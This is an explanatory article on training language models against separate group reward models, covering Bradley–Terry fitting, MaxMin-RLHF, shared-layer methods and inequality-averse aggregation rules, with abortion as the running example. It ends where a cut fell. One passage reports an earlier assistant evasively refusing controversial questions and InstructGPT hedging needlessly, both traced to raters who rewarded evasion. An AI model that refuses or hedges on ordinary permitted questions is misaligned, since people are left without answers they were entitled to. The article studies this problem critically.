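# Training language models against several group reward models so that opposing groups accept the same answer

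## How models learn from human preferences, and what changes when people disagree

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human opinion. People compare a language model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually pools everyone's judgements into one score. In a variant meant for questions that divide people, developers fit a separate scoring model to each demographic or ideological group, combine the groups' scores by a fixed formula, and train the language model on the result. They hope this produces answers that opposing groups can all accept.

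But opposing groups can accept the same answer because it represents both their views or because it says nothing they object to. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 people in the United States to rate AI answers on 20 issues, including "Should abortion be legal?" For one-sided answers, they told OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to argue for one side in 150 words and to state the arguments as plain facts, without attributing them to supporters. For balanced answers, they had the same model write a short opening, a paragraph of equal length for each side, and a closing on the trade-offs that favoured neither. A model could also answer that abortion is a difficult and personal matter, that people feel strongly about it, and that anyone forming a view should consult a range of sources. Supporters and opponents of legal abortion could both find nothing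 to object to in that answer, but neither would find their own view in it.

A *two-sided answer* states the position and reasons of each opposing group in a form that its members would recognise. An *evasive answer*, also called the bland common denominator, avoids objection by saying little that any group could dispute. *Coverage* is the share of the relevant viewpoints that an answer represents. If abortion has two main positions, a two-sided answer has full coverage, an answer that represents only one position has half, and an evasive answer has none. "Some people want abortion to be legal and others do not" is evasive even though it names both positions, because it gives neither group's reasons.

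Opposing groups might accept either an answer that presents both sides or one that evades the question. Whether training against group reward models produces the first kind or the second is an open question.

### Feedback training in three steps

Training models on human preferences predates today's chatbots. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how people watched pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and picked the clip they preferred. They could also call a tie. If they said the two clips couldn't be compared, the researchers left the pair out. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Their procedure has three steps.

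The first step is supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This produces a starting version of the *policy*, the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

Next comes the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking breaks down into pairs: nine answers give 36 of them. To turn pairwise choices into scores, the researchers used a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

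P(a preferred to b | x) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))]

Here x is the prompt, a and b are two answers to it, and r(x, a) is the score of answer a. The exponential function, exp, makes every score positive, so the fraction lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability. This probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. The formula predicts an even split when the gap is zero, that 73% of choices will go to the higher-scoring answer when it is one, and that 95% will when it is three. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to maximize the probability that the formula gives to the choices people made.

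Adding ten points to every answer's score changes none of a reward model's predictions, so its zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set theirs so that the examples their contractors wrote averaged zero. This choice is a routine detail with one reward model, but with two, a score of 2 from one group's model and a score of 3 from the other's cannot be compared until someone puts them on a common scale.

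In the last step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards the answers that score well. The standard objective is:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The policy is π, and y is an answer sampled from it. E is the average over prompts and sampled answers, so the first term is the average reward. The second term is a penalty for moving away from π_ref, a frozen copy of the policy from the end of step one, and β sets the weight of this penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved. Each answer sampled from the new policy gets a score, the logarithm of its new probability divided by its probability under π_ref, and the divergence is the average of these scores. It is zero if the policy has not changed.

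The penalty is there because the reward model is only a prediction, fitted to a limited set of comparisons. Push hard enough on its score and the policy may drift into text that scores well for reasons no rater had in mind. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the exact solution for an idealised policy that can take any form. In the notation above it is:

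π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the exponential of its reward divided by β. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by one point, the higher-scoring answer ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. Small errors in how a reward model combines conflicting preferences can therefore become large differences in what the policy writes. The old probability also matters, so if the starting model rarely writes good two-sided answers, they must have a much higher reward to become common.

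### What happens to disagreement

The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues had only one person judge most comparisons, so the data could not show where a second person would have chosen differently. They acknowledged that the preferences they had captured were those of a small team, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who followed the researchers' instructions. They also wrote that no system can match everyone's preferences at once.

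When raters split evenly between two answers, the Bradley–Terry formula gives both the same score, whether the raters were indifferent or came from two camps that each detested the other's choice. Halpern and colleagues argue that when people really disagree, fitting one reward model amounts to holding a vote whose rule is implicit in the training formula. With unlimited comparisons and no limits on the form of the reward model, that rule is the Borda count from voting theory, which ranks answers by how often each beats a randomly drawn rival. It favours broadly tolerable answers, and an old complaint is that bland options do well at the expense of distinctive ones.

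The abortion example shows when that complaint would apply. Suppose half the raters want abortion to be legal and half do not, and they compare four answers: one arguing for each side, one two-sided and one evasive. Every rater ranks their own side's answer first and the opposing side's last, so each one-sided answer wins half of its comparisons. The two-sided and evasive answers also each win half of their comparisons with the one-sided answers, so their overall results depend on which of the two the raters prefer. If everyone prefers the evasive answer, it wins two thirds of its comparisons and the two-sided answer wins one third. If everyone prefers the two-sided answer, the figures swap. The same rule can favor a bland answer or one that covers both sides, depending on whether raters dislike vagueness more than a fair hearing for their opponents.

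There is some evidence that human raters reward evasion. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that an earlier Anthropic assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and that after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The paper traces this habit to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. InstructGPT had a milder form of the problem. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. Ouyang and colleagues had told their contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. They suspected that the contractors had rewarded hedging too, and that the reward model had learned to do the same.

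Both cases involve real people's ratings and real training, but neither tests opposing political groups. Bai and colleagues dealt with harmful requests, and the explanation for the pumpkin answer is a suspicion nobody had tested experimentally. Both cases suggest that the instructions given to raters matter alongside the raters' own tastes. Bai and colleagues later had crowdworkers compare new models, with instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

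### Three kinds of pluralism and a fourth aim

If one pooled score handles disagreement poorly, developers need to decide what they want from a model instead. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three possibilities, and most later work starts from them.

*Overton pluralism* means including or synthesising all the reasonable answers to a question in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, political science's term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The two-sided answer on abortion is the simplest case. The hard part is deciding which answers count as reasonable, since a generous definition can give a fringe claim equal standing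 with a well-supported one. Wide coverage is also different from a cautious, centrist tone. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which coverage had a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality.

A *steerable* model answers from the perspective a user asks for. For example, it should answer faithfully as either an opponent or a supporter of legal abortion would, depending on the request. Ouyang and colleagues had already suggested something similar, with different models for groups that hold different values, but noted that these models might still affect everyone else. Broadly defined perspectives also encourage stereotypes, and readers who ask only for their own side's view won't see the other side's.

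*Distributional pluralism* means that a model's sampled answers match the distribution of views in a population. If 60% of the population thought abortion should be legal, 60% of the answers should be in favour. This suits simulated surveys better than conversation, where each person sees a single answer. Sorensen and colleagues also found signs that ordinary alignment training makes the match worse. On multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys, the distance between the answers of Google's Gemma 7B model and those of Americans rose from 0.36 before such training to 0.52 after it, where zero would mean identical distributions. The distance also rose in nearly all their other comparisons.

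Researchers have not given these aims equal attention. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) sorted 29 papers by aim and by whose preferences they used as the standard, counting a paper more than once if it covered several combinations. Of the 38 resulting entries, 18 concerned distributional pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism and only four Overton pluralism, the aim closest to coverage. These counts reflect the survey's rules for selecting papers.

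A fourth aim is to train one model to satisfy all groups at once. Sorensen and colleagues come close to this with their jury-pluralistic benchmark. Each member of a chosen jury has a function that scores any answer, and a welfare function combines the scores into one. The researchers present the benchmark as a way to evaluate models, but add that once designers have picked the jury and the welfare function, established training methods can maximise the combined score.

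Such training may or may not produce Overton pluralism. Approval measures readers' reactions rather than which views the text contains, so an answer can have high approval and low coverage, or the reverse. Wu and Bodhwani warn against assuming that broad agreement, or a better outcome for the worst-off group, will preserve the range of disagreement. The abortion ratings from Stray and colleagues, in which real people judged finished texts, give a reason to take this warning seriously. Conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one arguing their side, and the researchers attributed large drops like this to dislike of seeing the other side included at all. An evasive answer would avoid that objection, but the survey did not include a deliberately evasive one, so it is unknown whether conservatives would have preferred it to the balanced answer. Developers who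 want coverage can also train for it directly, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does with a single small model, and leave the groups' approval out of the target.

### From group scores to a trained model

A system that aims to satisfy several groups starts by scoring an answer separately for each group, using a *group reward model* that predicts how that group would judge it. Developers either fit the model to that group's judgements alone or give it the group's identity as an input.

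An *aggregation rule* then combines the scores into one number, and the choice of rule can determine whether a two-sided answer or an evasive one scores higher. Suppose that, on a common 0-to-1 scale, a two-sided answer gets 0.8 from one group and 0.5 from the other, while an evasive answer gets 0.6 from both. Averaging the scores favours the two-sided answer, by 0.65 to 0.6, but using only the less satisfied group's score favours the evasive one, by 0.6 to 0.5.

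Finally, developers can train the policy on the combined score, substituting it for the single reward in the objective above and keeping the KL penalty. For example, in *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) inferred groups from patterns in the comparisons, fitted a reward model to each, and trained the policy to benefit the group that fared worst. Alternatively, developers can leave the policy unchanged, have it write several candidate answers, and show the user the one with the highest combined score. Selection is simpler, but it can only choose from what the policy has written, so if every candidate is evasive, the chosen answer will be too.

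## Fitting a separate reward model to each group

Suppose that one group supplies 80% of the comparisons in a dataset and another supplies 20%. Members of the larger group prefer answer a to answer b 90% of the time, and members of the smaller group prefer it 10% of the time. In the pooled data, a wins 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of the comparisons. A reward model fitted to all the data learns to predict 74%, which is fairly close to the majority's 90% but far from the minority's 10%.

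Chakraborty and colleagues proved the general version. Let p_u be the probability that a member of group u prefers one answer to another, and let η(u) be the group's share of the comparisons. When developers fit a single reward model, the loss they minimise is lowest if the model's predicted probability equals

p* = Σ η(u) · p_u

where the sum runs over the groups. This is the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by size. Size here means share of the data, so a group that makes up half the country but supplies a tenth of the ratings counts for a tenth.

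The pooled model averages people's choices, not the strength of their preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 90% preference corresponds to a score gap of 2.2, in favour of a for the majority and b for the minority. The size-weighted average of those gaps is 1.3 in favour of a, but the pooled model learns a gap of 1.0, which corresponds to a 74% preference for a. A population in which every person chose a 74% of the time would produce the same data, but its average gap would be 1.0. Without knowing who made each choice, nobody can tell the two populations apart and so recover the average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves this in general for anonymous comparisons.

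With three or more answers, a single reward model usually can't match even the averaged choices. Suppose the majority prefers b to a third answer c 90% of the time, while the minority does so 10% of the time. In the pooled data, 74% choose a over b and 74% choose b over c. Score gaps add up, so a reward model that matched both figures would predict that 89% choose a over c. If each group follows its own Bradley–Terry model, the true figure is 79%. The fitted model therefore can't match all three figures, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that it ranks answers by Borda count, the voting rule that Halpern and colleagues also identified.

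A single score also hides disagreement. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) instead predict a mean and a variance for each answer, so that a contested answer can get a high variance. Comparisons alone can't determine both numbers, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The researchers therefore also used other reward models or AI judges to label whether each answer's quality passes a low threshold and whether it passes a high one. A model trained this way can flag an answer as contested without knowing anyone's group, but a developer who wants to protect a particular group also needs to know which group objects.

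### Why small, distinctive groups lose most

To work out how much a group loses, Chakraborty and colleagues assume unlimited data and a fixed set of groups, each of which follows its own Bradley–Terry model. They also assume that a reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the numbers that represent the text inside the model, and that these features never exceed a size D. Call the pooled model's weights φ* and the weights of a model fitted to group u alone φ_u. Their Lemma 1 is:

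‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε · (1 − η(u)) / 4D

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights. On the right, ε measures how unusual group u is, using some other group j as a reference point. The distance between two groups is the difference between their choice probabilities, from 0 if they always choose alike to 1 if they always choose differently. Then ε is the distance from u to j minus the largest distance from any remaining group to j.

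The proof has three steps. First, a change in the weights can shift the predicted probabilities by only a limited amount, so if the pooled model's predictions are far from the group's preferences, its weights must also be far from the group's weights. Second, by the triangle inequality, the distance from u to the pooled preferences is at least the distance from u to j minus the distance from j to the pooled preferences. Third, the pooled preferences are a weighted average, so j can't be further from them than its average distance from all the groups. Combining these steps gives the factor 1 − η(u), the share of the data that comes from groups other than u.

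With only two groups, ε is the distance between them, and the pooled prediction misses each group by that distance times the other group's share of the data. In the opening example, the distance is 0.8, so the pooled model misses the minority by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the majority by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The error for a group therefore grows as its preferences become more unusual and as it supplies less of the data.

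The lemma doesn't cover every small group. For a centrist group between two extremes, ε is negative and the bound is uninformative. In the proof, "minority" means the group with the most unusual preferences, which isn't necessarily the smallest.

Theorem 1 carries the result over to the trained policy. It concerns the *alignment gap*: how much better off group u would be, by its own reward and after the KL penalty, with a policy trained only for that group than with the policy trained on the pooled reward. The published bound is:

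alignment gap ≥ λ · ε · (1 − η(u)) / (64 · β² · L · D²)

Here β is the weight of the KL penalty, so a weaker penalty raises the bound. λ measures how well the data cover the features, and is zero if some combination of features never varies. The proof applies Lemma 1 to a squared distance, so ε(1 − η(u)) should appear squared. Squaring it makes the bound smaller but doesn't change its direction.

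L is a bigger limitation. The proof assumes that every possible answer has at least some minimum probability, and L is one divided by that minimum. A language model can write so many different answers that the minimum must be tiny, which makes L huge and the guaranteed gap close to zero. The theorem shows that a gap exists and what makes it grow, but only experiments can show whether it is large.

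Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it compares a shared policy with one made for a single group. When groups want different things, any shared policy will fall short of that standard for at least one group, even if each group has its own reward model. They acknowledge this, which is why they also need their worst-off rule. Separate models preserve information about what each group wants, so developers can choose a trade-off instead of letting the groups' shares of the data determine it.

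To test the reward model, the researchers had GPT-4 simulate two groups of raters, one told to prefer answers that an elementary school student could easily understand and the other to prefer answers that only a PhD student in the field could. The researchers fitted a single reward model to mixtures of the two groups' choices and measured how often it predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Average of the two |
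|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

Most of the drop in accuracy for the minority happens at small imbalances. At 2:1 the model already does slightly worse than chance for the minority, and at 10:1 it gets the minority's choice wrong 58% of the time. A developer might not notice, because overall accuracy on test data with the same 10:1 mix would be about 0.69, the same as when the groups were equal.

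In a smaller experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews using a single reward. A sentiment classifier stood in for the 80% of raters who wanted positive reviews, and a length rule stood in for the 20% who wanted short ones. The trained model wrote positive reviews but didn't keep them short, so the minority lost out even though a review can easily be both.

### Known groups and discovered groups

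The simplest way to obtain groups is to ask raters for their age, religion or party, and then fit one reward model to each group's comparisons. Often nobody has recorded this information. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore infer the groups from the choices themselves with expectation-maximisation, a standard method for data whose categories are hidden. The idea of fitting clusters of Bradley–Terry models this way is older than language models: *Latent Preference Bandits* (2025) credits it to work by Vigneau and colleagues in 1999. The version in MaxMin-RLHF works as follows:

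1. Choose the number of groups and start with one pretrained reward model for each.
2. For every person, take the probability that a given reward model assigns to each of their choices and multiply these together. Do this for all the reward models, and put the person in the group whose model gives the highest product.
3. Refit each reward model to the comparisons made by the people now in its group.
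4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.

The method depends on knowing which choices came from the same person and on having enough choices from each person. Suppose one model gives each of a person's choices a probability of 0.6 and another gives each 0.5. After one choice, the first model's probability is only 1.2 times the second's, but after ten choices, the product of its probabilities is about six times as large.

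The researchers tested the algorithm on three pairs of groups, which had opposite instructions about reading level, length or friendliness. For each pair, GPT-4 simulated 60 users, 30 from each group. By the fourth round the algorithm had put every user in the right group, and the researchers report similarly good results for all three pairs. But the conditions were favourable, because the groups were the same size, the algorithm started with the correct number of groups, and all the members of a group followed the same one-line instruction. Real people have no such instruction, and nobody can check the groups the algorithm finds among them against a correct grouping.

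The members of a discovered group may also not share values. *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses expectation-maximisation to separate attentive raters from casual ones, a difference unrelated to what they want. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) explains that a split vote can come from lasting differences between raters, from something that a forced choice hides, such as indifference, or from both. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a finding by Chidambaram and colleagues that pairwise choices alone can be too little to separate hidden groups, and that richer feedback, such as rankings of three answers, may be necessary. A developer who discovers two groups in data about abortion therefore has to inspect what the members chose before calling them supporters and opponents.

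### When a group has little data

Dividing the data among groups leaves less to train each reward model, which hurts small groups most. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) reran the film-review experiment with different minority shares. With MaxMin-RLHF, the minority's results approached the majority's only once the minority share reached about 20%. Below that, the minority's results got worse as its share shrank, and fell well short of what a policy trained on the minority's true reward could achieve. The method protected very small groups poorly because their reward models were inaccurate.

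Their remedy is to learn what the groups have in common from everyone's data. A reward model of the usual kind ends in a layer with one weight for each of an answer's d features, and a separate model for each group has to learn all d weights from that group alone. In SharedRep-RLHF, group u's weights are instead:

θ_u = B · w_u

B is a table with d rows and K columns, where K is usually much smaller than d. Each column represents a trait that people may care about, such as brevity. All the groups share B, so everyone's comparisons help to fit it. The K weights in w_u are specific to each group and give its mix of traits. The weights add up to one. None can be negative, so groups that want opposite things need a column for each direction.

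The advantage shows up in the limits on estimation error, which hold with high probability:

separate models: error ≤ C₁ · √(c/N_u + λb²)

shared layer: error ≤ C₂ · √(c/N + λb²)

N_u is the number of comparisons from group u, and N is the total from all groups. The C's are constants, and c depends on the number of features and the confidence required. λb² is a regularisation term that shrinks if developers reduce λ as the data grow. If a minority supplied 100 of 10,000 comparisons, replacing N_u with N makes the first term under the root a hundred times smaller, which cuts its contribution to the error about tenfold.

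The second bound can't hold for groups of every size. If a group supplied no comparisons, its mix of traits would remain unknown however much data the others supplied. With the shared layer, the model still has to learn K numbers from a small group's comparisons, rather than d. The two bounds also weigh errors differently: the first gives most weight to the kinds of answers that the group itself compared, and the second to those that everyone compared.

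After fitting the shared model, Mukherjee and colleagues subtract an allowance for uncertainty from its rewards, so that the policy doesn't learn to favor answers that score well only because there is little data about them. They then train for the worst-off group, as in MaxMin-RLHF. The number of comparisons sufficient to identify this group grows with the inverse fourth power of a measure of how clearly it stands out, so halving this measure multiplies that number by 16.

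They tested the method on two tasks with artificial groups. For film reviews, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority's score was 70% positivity and 30% brevity. For school maths problems, the majority's score was 80% brevity and 20% correctness, and the minority's was 80% teaching through guiding questions and 20% correctness. The table gives the minority's win rate, which is the percentage of prompts on which the trained policy's answer had a higher true minority score than the answer of a reference policy that had learned from the true scores.

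| Minority share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared layer | Maths, separate models | Maths, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4 | 25.3 | 19.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 25.2 | 26.0 | 4.9 | 25.3 |
| 10% | 28.3 | 31.8 | 11.4 | 28.9 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 30.5 | 24.9 |
| 20% | 24.0 | 31.5 | 31.7 | 22.8 |

On reviews, the shared layer did better than separate models at every minority share, by 0.8 to 7.5 percentage points. On maths, it did better by 10 to 20 points when the minority supplied a tenth of the data or less, but worse by 6 points at 15% and by 9 at 20%. The largest gain, at 5%, is largely due to very poor results from the separate models, which did far better at 1% with even less data. Chance differences between training runs probably explain part of that discrepancy. The results support sharing for very small groups, but a group with a sixth of the data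 may be better off with its own model.

In both tasks, the groups shared a preference by design, for brevity in one and correctness in the other. Supporters and opponents of legal abortion probably share some preferences too, such as for clear and accurate writing, and a shared layer could learn those from everyone. But they want answers to take opposite sides, and neither task tested that kind of conflict.

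### Are demographic groups the right unit?

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate their method partly with differences by race, age and gender. Whether those are useful groups depends on how much they explain. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest audit of reward models by demographic group. The researchers tested nine public reward models on PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from around the world rated chatbot answers and reported their age, gender, employment, education, marital status, English proficiency, religion, ethnicity and location. For each group, they counted how often a reward model and the group's members agreed on which of two answers was better. They then took the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement.

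The gaps were largest for religion, at 7.8 to 16.1 percentage points depending on the reward model, followed by ethnicity (3.5 to 8.4), location (2.7 to 8.1) and gender (0.8 to 5.6). These ranges somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because the widest gap among ten religious categories, some of them small, will tend to exceed the gap among three gender categories even if the attributes matter equally. For one reward model, a 10-point gap by religion was not statistically significant. Training data also affected the gaps, which were 14.9 and 9.9 points by religion for two reward models built on the same base model.

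Li and colleagues also asked language models, including GPT-4o, to answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, and had reward models score the answers. On average, non-religious perspectives scored −6.3, against −7.1 for Muslim and −7.2 for Buddhist ones. These viewpoints were simulated, and an AI's imitation of a Buddhist may simply be a worse answer than its imitation of an atheist. The researchers then fine-tuned two reward models to give paired answers from different groups the same score. This cut the average agreement gap from about 6 points to 3, but lowered the models' scores on standard tests of reward-model quality by 3 to 11 points. There is a limit to this method, because a model that gave every answer the same score would pass the fairness test perfectly but could not tell good answers from bad.

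Developers who instead fit one reward model and give it the group's identity as an input face a related problem. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested a recent reward model by changing only the demographic attribute in the prompt, and found that identical answers scored systematically higher when the prompt described someone white or male. If a group label had the same effect, it could raise all of one group's scores and distort comparisons between groups.

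Groups can differ on average even when group membership predicts little about what an individual wants. In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025), the odds were 799 to 1 that toxicity lowered younger people's ratings more than older people's, but 1.3 to 1 for a difference between men and women, which is almost no evidence either way. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that adding a rater's background to a language model's prompt barely helped it reproduce that person's labels. Adding gender raised the agreement between Meta's Llama model and human raters from 0.347 to 0.350, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Listing all the attributes together made every model substantially worse. These results show how well language models use demographic labels, and a reward model fitted to the group's own choices might do better.

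Demographics seem to help more on divisive questions. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that personal attributes improved predictions of survey answers where views varied widely and worsened them where most people agreed. The choice of attributes also matters. In *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), adding religion and ethnicity to age and gender improved the match between predicted and actual opinions by 0.199 on one benchmark but only 0.023 on another, and then adding education made almost no difference.

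For political questions, party is a better dividing line than gender. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared real answers to Pew Research Center surveys. Democrats' most common answer differed from Republicans' on 939 of 1,065 questions, while men's differed from women's on 450. Among three income groups, at least one had a different most common answer on only 648 questions, even though three groups have more chances to disagree than two.

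Even with better-chosen groups, separate models can be more accurate for some groups than for others. Zhao and colleagues trained four language models separately for each group, using the same amount of data for the groups they compared. All the groups' models got better at choosing their group's most common answer, but the Democratic models started ahead and gained more, so the gap between the parties roughly doubled. The men's models started ahead of the women's, but the women's gained about three times as much and finished ahead.

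### When a group is itself divided

Chakraborty and colleagues' averaging result applies within a group as well as to the whole population. Suppose 60% of a party's members prefer answer a to answer b with 90% probability, and the other 40% prefer b just as strongly. Members then choose a over b 58% of the time overall, so the party's reward model scores the two answers only 0.3 apart, while a model fitted to either faction alone would score them 2.2 apart. The party appears nearly indifferent, although its members have strong preferences.

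This also affects the combined reward. If the opposing party is united, its reward model has a gap of 2.2, and a rule that adds the two parties' scores will mostly follow that party. The smaller faction also loses influence within its own party, for the same reason that the minority lost influence in the pooled data.

Training on a group's most common answer hides even more of the disagreement within the group. Zhao and colleagues used this answer as the preferred one in every training pair, so a group split 51 to 49 gives the same signal as a unanimous one. Two parties whose most common answers to a survey question differ may therefore be barely apart, with each split almost evenly. Zhao and colleagues don't claim to reproduce the spread of opinion within a group.

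Splitting the groups into smaller ones reduces the averaging but again leaves too little data for each. On an issue such as abortion, developers can instead group people by their position on it, which puts a party's dissenters with the people they agree with. They can also drop groups and condition the reward model on what each person has written about the issue. Both options require asking people about the specific issue, because a general preference dataset with demographic labels doesn't include their views on it.

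## Combining the groups' scores into one reward

The average and the minimum, two rules for combining the groups' scores, belong to a family of rules that differ only in one setting, α:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + u_n^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to u_n are the n groups' scores, which must be positive, and α measures aversion to inequality. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) used this family of formulas in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* to choose statements for people who disagreed. At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary average. At α = 1 it would divide by zero, but as α approaches 1 the result approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the scores' product. As α grows without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. Many papers write the exponent 1 − α as a single letter, which equals 1 for the average and approaches minus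 infinity for the minimum.

The family follows from a few requirements. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including monotonicity (a group's gain shouldn't lower the total), symmetry (swapping two groups makes no difference) and independence of scale (multiplying every group's scores by the same number doesn't change the ranking). Cousins developed these axioms in work that includes *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021). According to *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), the functions that satisfy them are exactly this family, in a version that lets groups have different weights.

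Differentiating the formula shows that a larger α gives more weight to gains for lower-scoring groups. If one group's score is 0.7 and another's is 0.45, a small gain for the second group counts (0.7/0.45)^α times as much as an equal gain for the first. This ratio is 1 at α = 0, about 1.6 at α = 1, and about 83 at α = 10.

### Four answers under three rules

Suppose that supporters and opponents of legal abortion score four answers from 0 to 1. With invented scores, the three best-known rules give these results:

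| Answer | Supporters | Opponents | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for legal abortion | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.550 | 0.424 | 0.20 |
| Argues against it | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.20 |
| Evasive | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| Two-sided | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.575 | 0.561 | 0.45 |

The two-sided answer has the highest average, but the answer for legal abortion is a close second even though opponents detest it. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) criticises averaging because high scores can hide a very low one, and because raising a satisfactory score adds as much to the reward as raising an unacceptable one. The result also depends on the groups' weights. If supporters had more than 56% of the weight, perhaps because they were more numerous, the answer arguing their side would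 have the highest average. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give all groups equal weight and acknowledge that this is a normative choice.

The geometric mean ranks answers exactly as the product does, and both rankings depend on percentage changes in the groups' scores. Moving from the evasive answer to the two-sided one raises supporters' score by 40% and lowers opponents' by 10%, so the product rises by 26%. The answer for legal abortion falls from second place to third because its low score from opponents now counts more. Halpern and colleagues give a simpler case, in which one answer is worth 2 to everybody and another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but the first answer has the higher product, 4 against 3. Using the product protects groups with low scores without giving them absolute priority, but the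 total score is somewhat lower.

Taking the minimum makes the reward depend only on the least satisfied group's score. The evasive answer wins here, 0.5 to 0.45, and would win even if supporters gave the two-sided answer a perfect score. If opponents' score for the two-sided answer rose from 0.45 to 0.6, that answer would win instead. Because both groups give the evasive answer the same score, another answer can beat it only if both groups prefer that answer. The minimum therefore favours evasion whenever one group so dislikes seeing the other side's case that it prefers an answer presenting neither.

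Between the product and the minimum, the evasive answer earns a higher reward than the two-sided answer only when α is high, above about 6.9 for the scores in the table. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group can therefore choose a fairly strong aversion to inequality without rewarding evasion, provided that the two-sided answer scores only slightly lower than the evasive one with one group and much higher with the other.

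Kim and colleagues suggest using a small portfolio of policies instead of committing to one α. Their algorithm chooses the policies so that, for every α from 0 upwards, at least one achieves a set fraction of the best possible combined score. For a health programme deciding which participants to contact, they built a portfolio of three policies with that fraction set at 60%. In the abortion example, the two-sided answer alone achieves at least 90% of the best score at every α. The choice of α hardly matters by that standard, even though it determines whether readers get both sides' reasons or neither's.

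Small gaps between combined scores also matter because of the KL penalty, which keeps the trained policy close to its starting point. Suppose that the starting policy gives the four answers equally often and that the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1. The exact solution that Halpern and colleagues give for an idealised policy then produces these probabilities when the reward is each answer's combined score:

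| Answer | Trained on average | Trained on geometric mean | Trained on minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for legal abortion | 29% | 13% | 3% |
| Argues against it | 17% | 10% | 3% |
| Evasive | 17% | 27% | 59% |
| Two-sided | 37% | 50% | 36% |

The average and the geometric mean both rank the two-sided answer first, but training on the average gives one-sided answers 46% of the time, twice as often as training on the geometric mean. Training on the minimum nearly eliminates one-sided answers, mostly replacing them with the evasive one.

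### The minimum for each answer or for the whole policy

In that calculation, each answer got its own combined score. A developer can instead average each group's scores over all prompts and sampled answers first, and combine the averages afterwards. For the minimum, the two targets are:

average per-answer minimum = E[min_u r_u(x, y)]

policy-level minimum = min_u E[r_u(x, y)]

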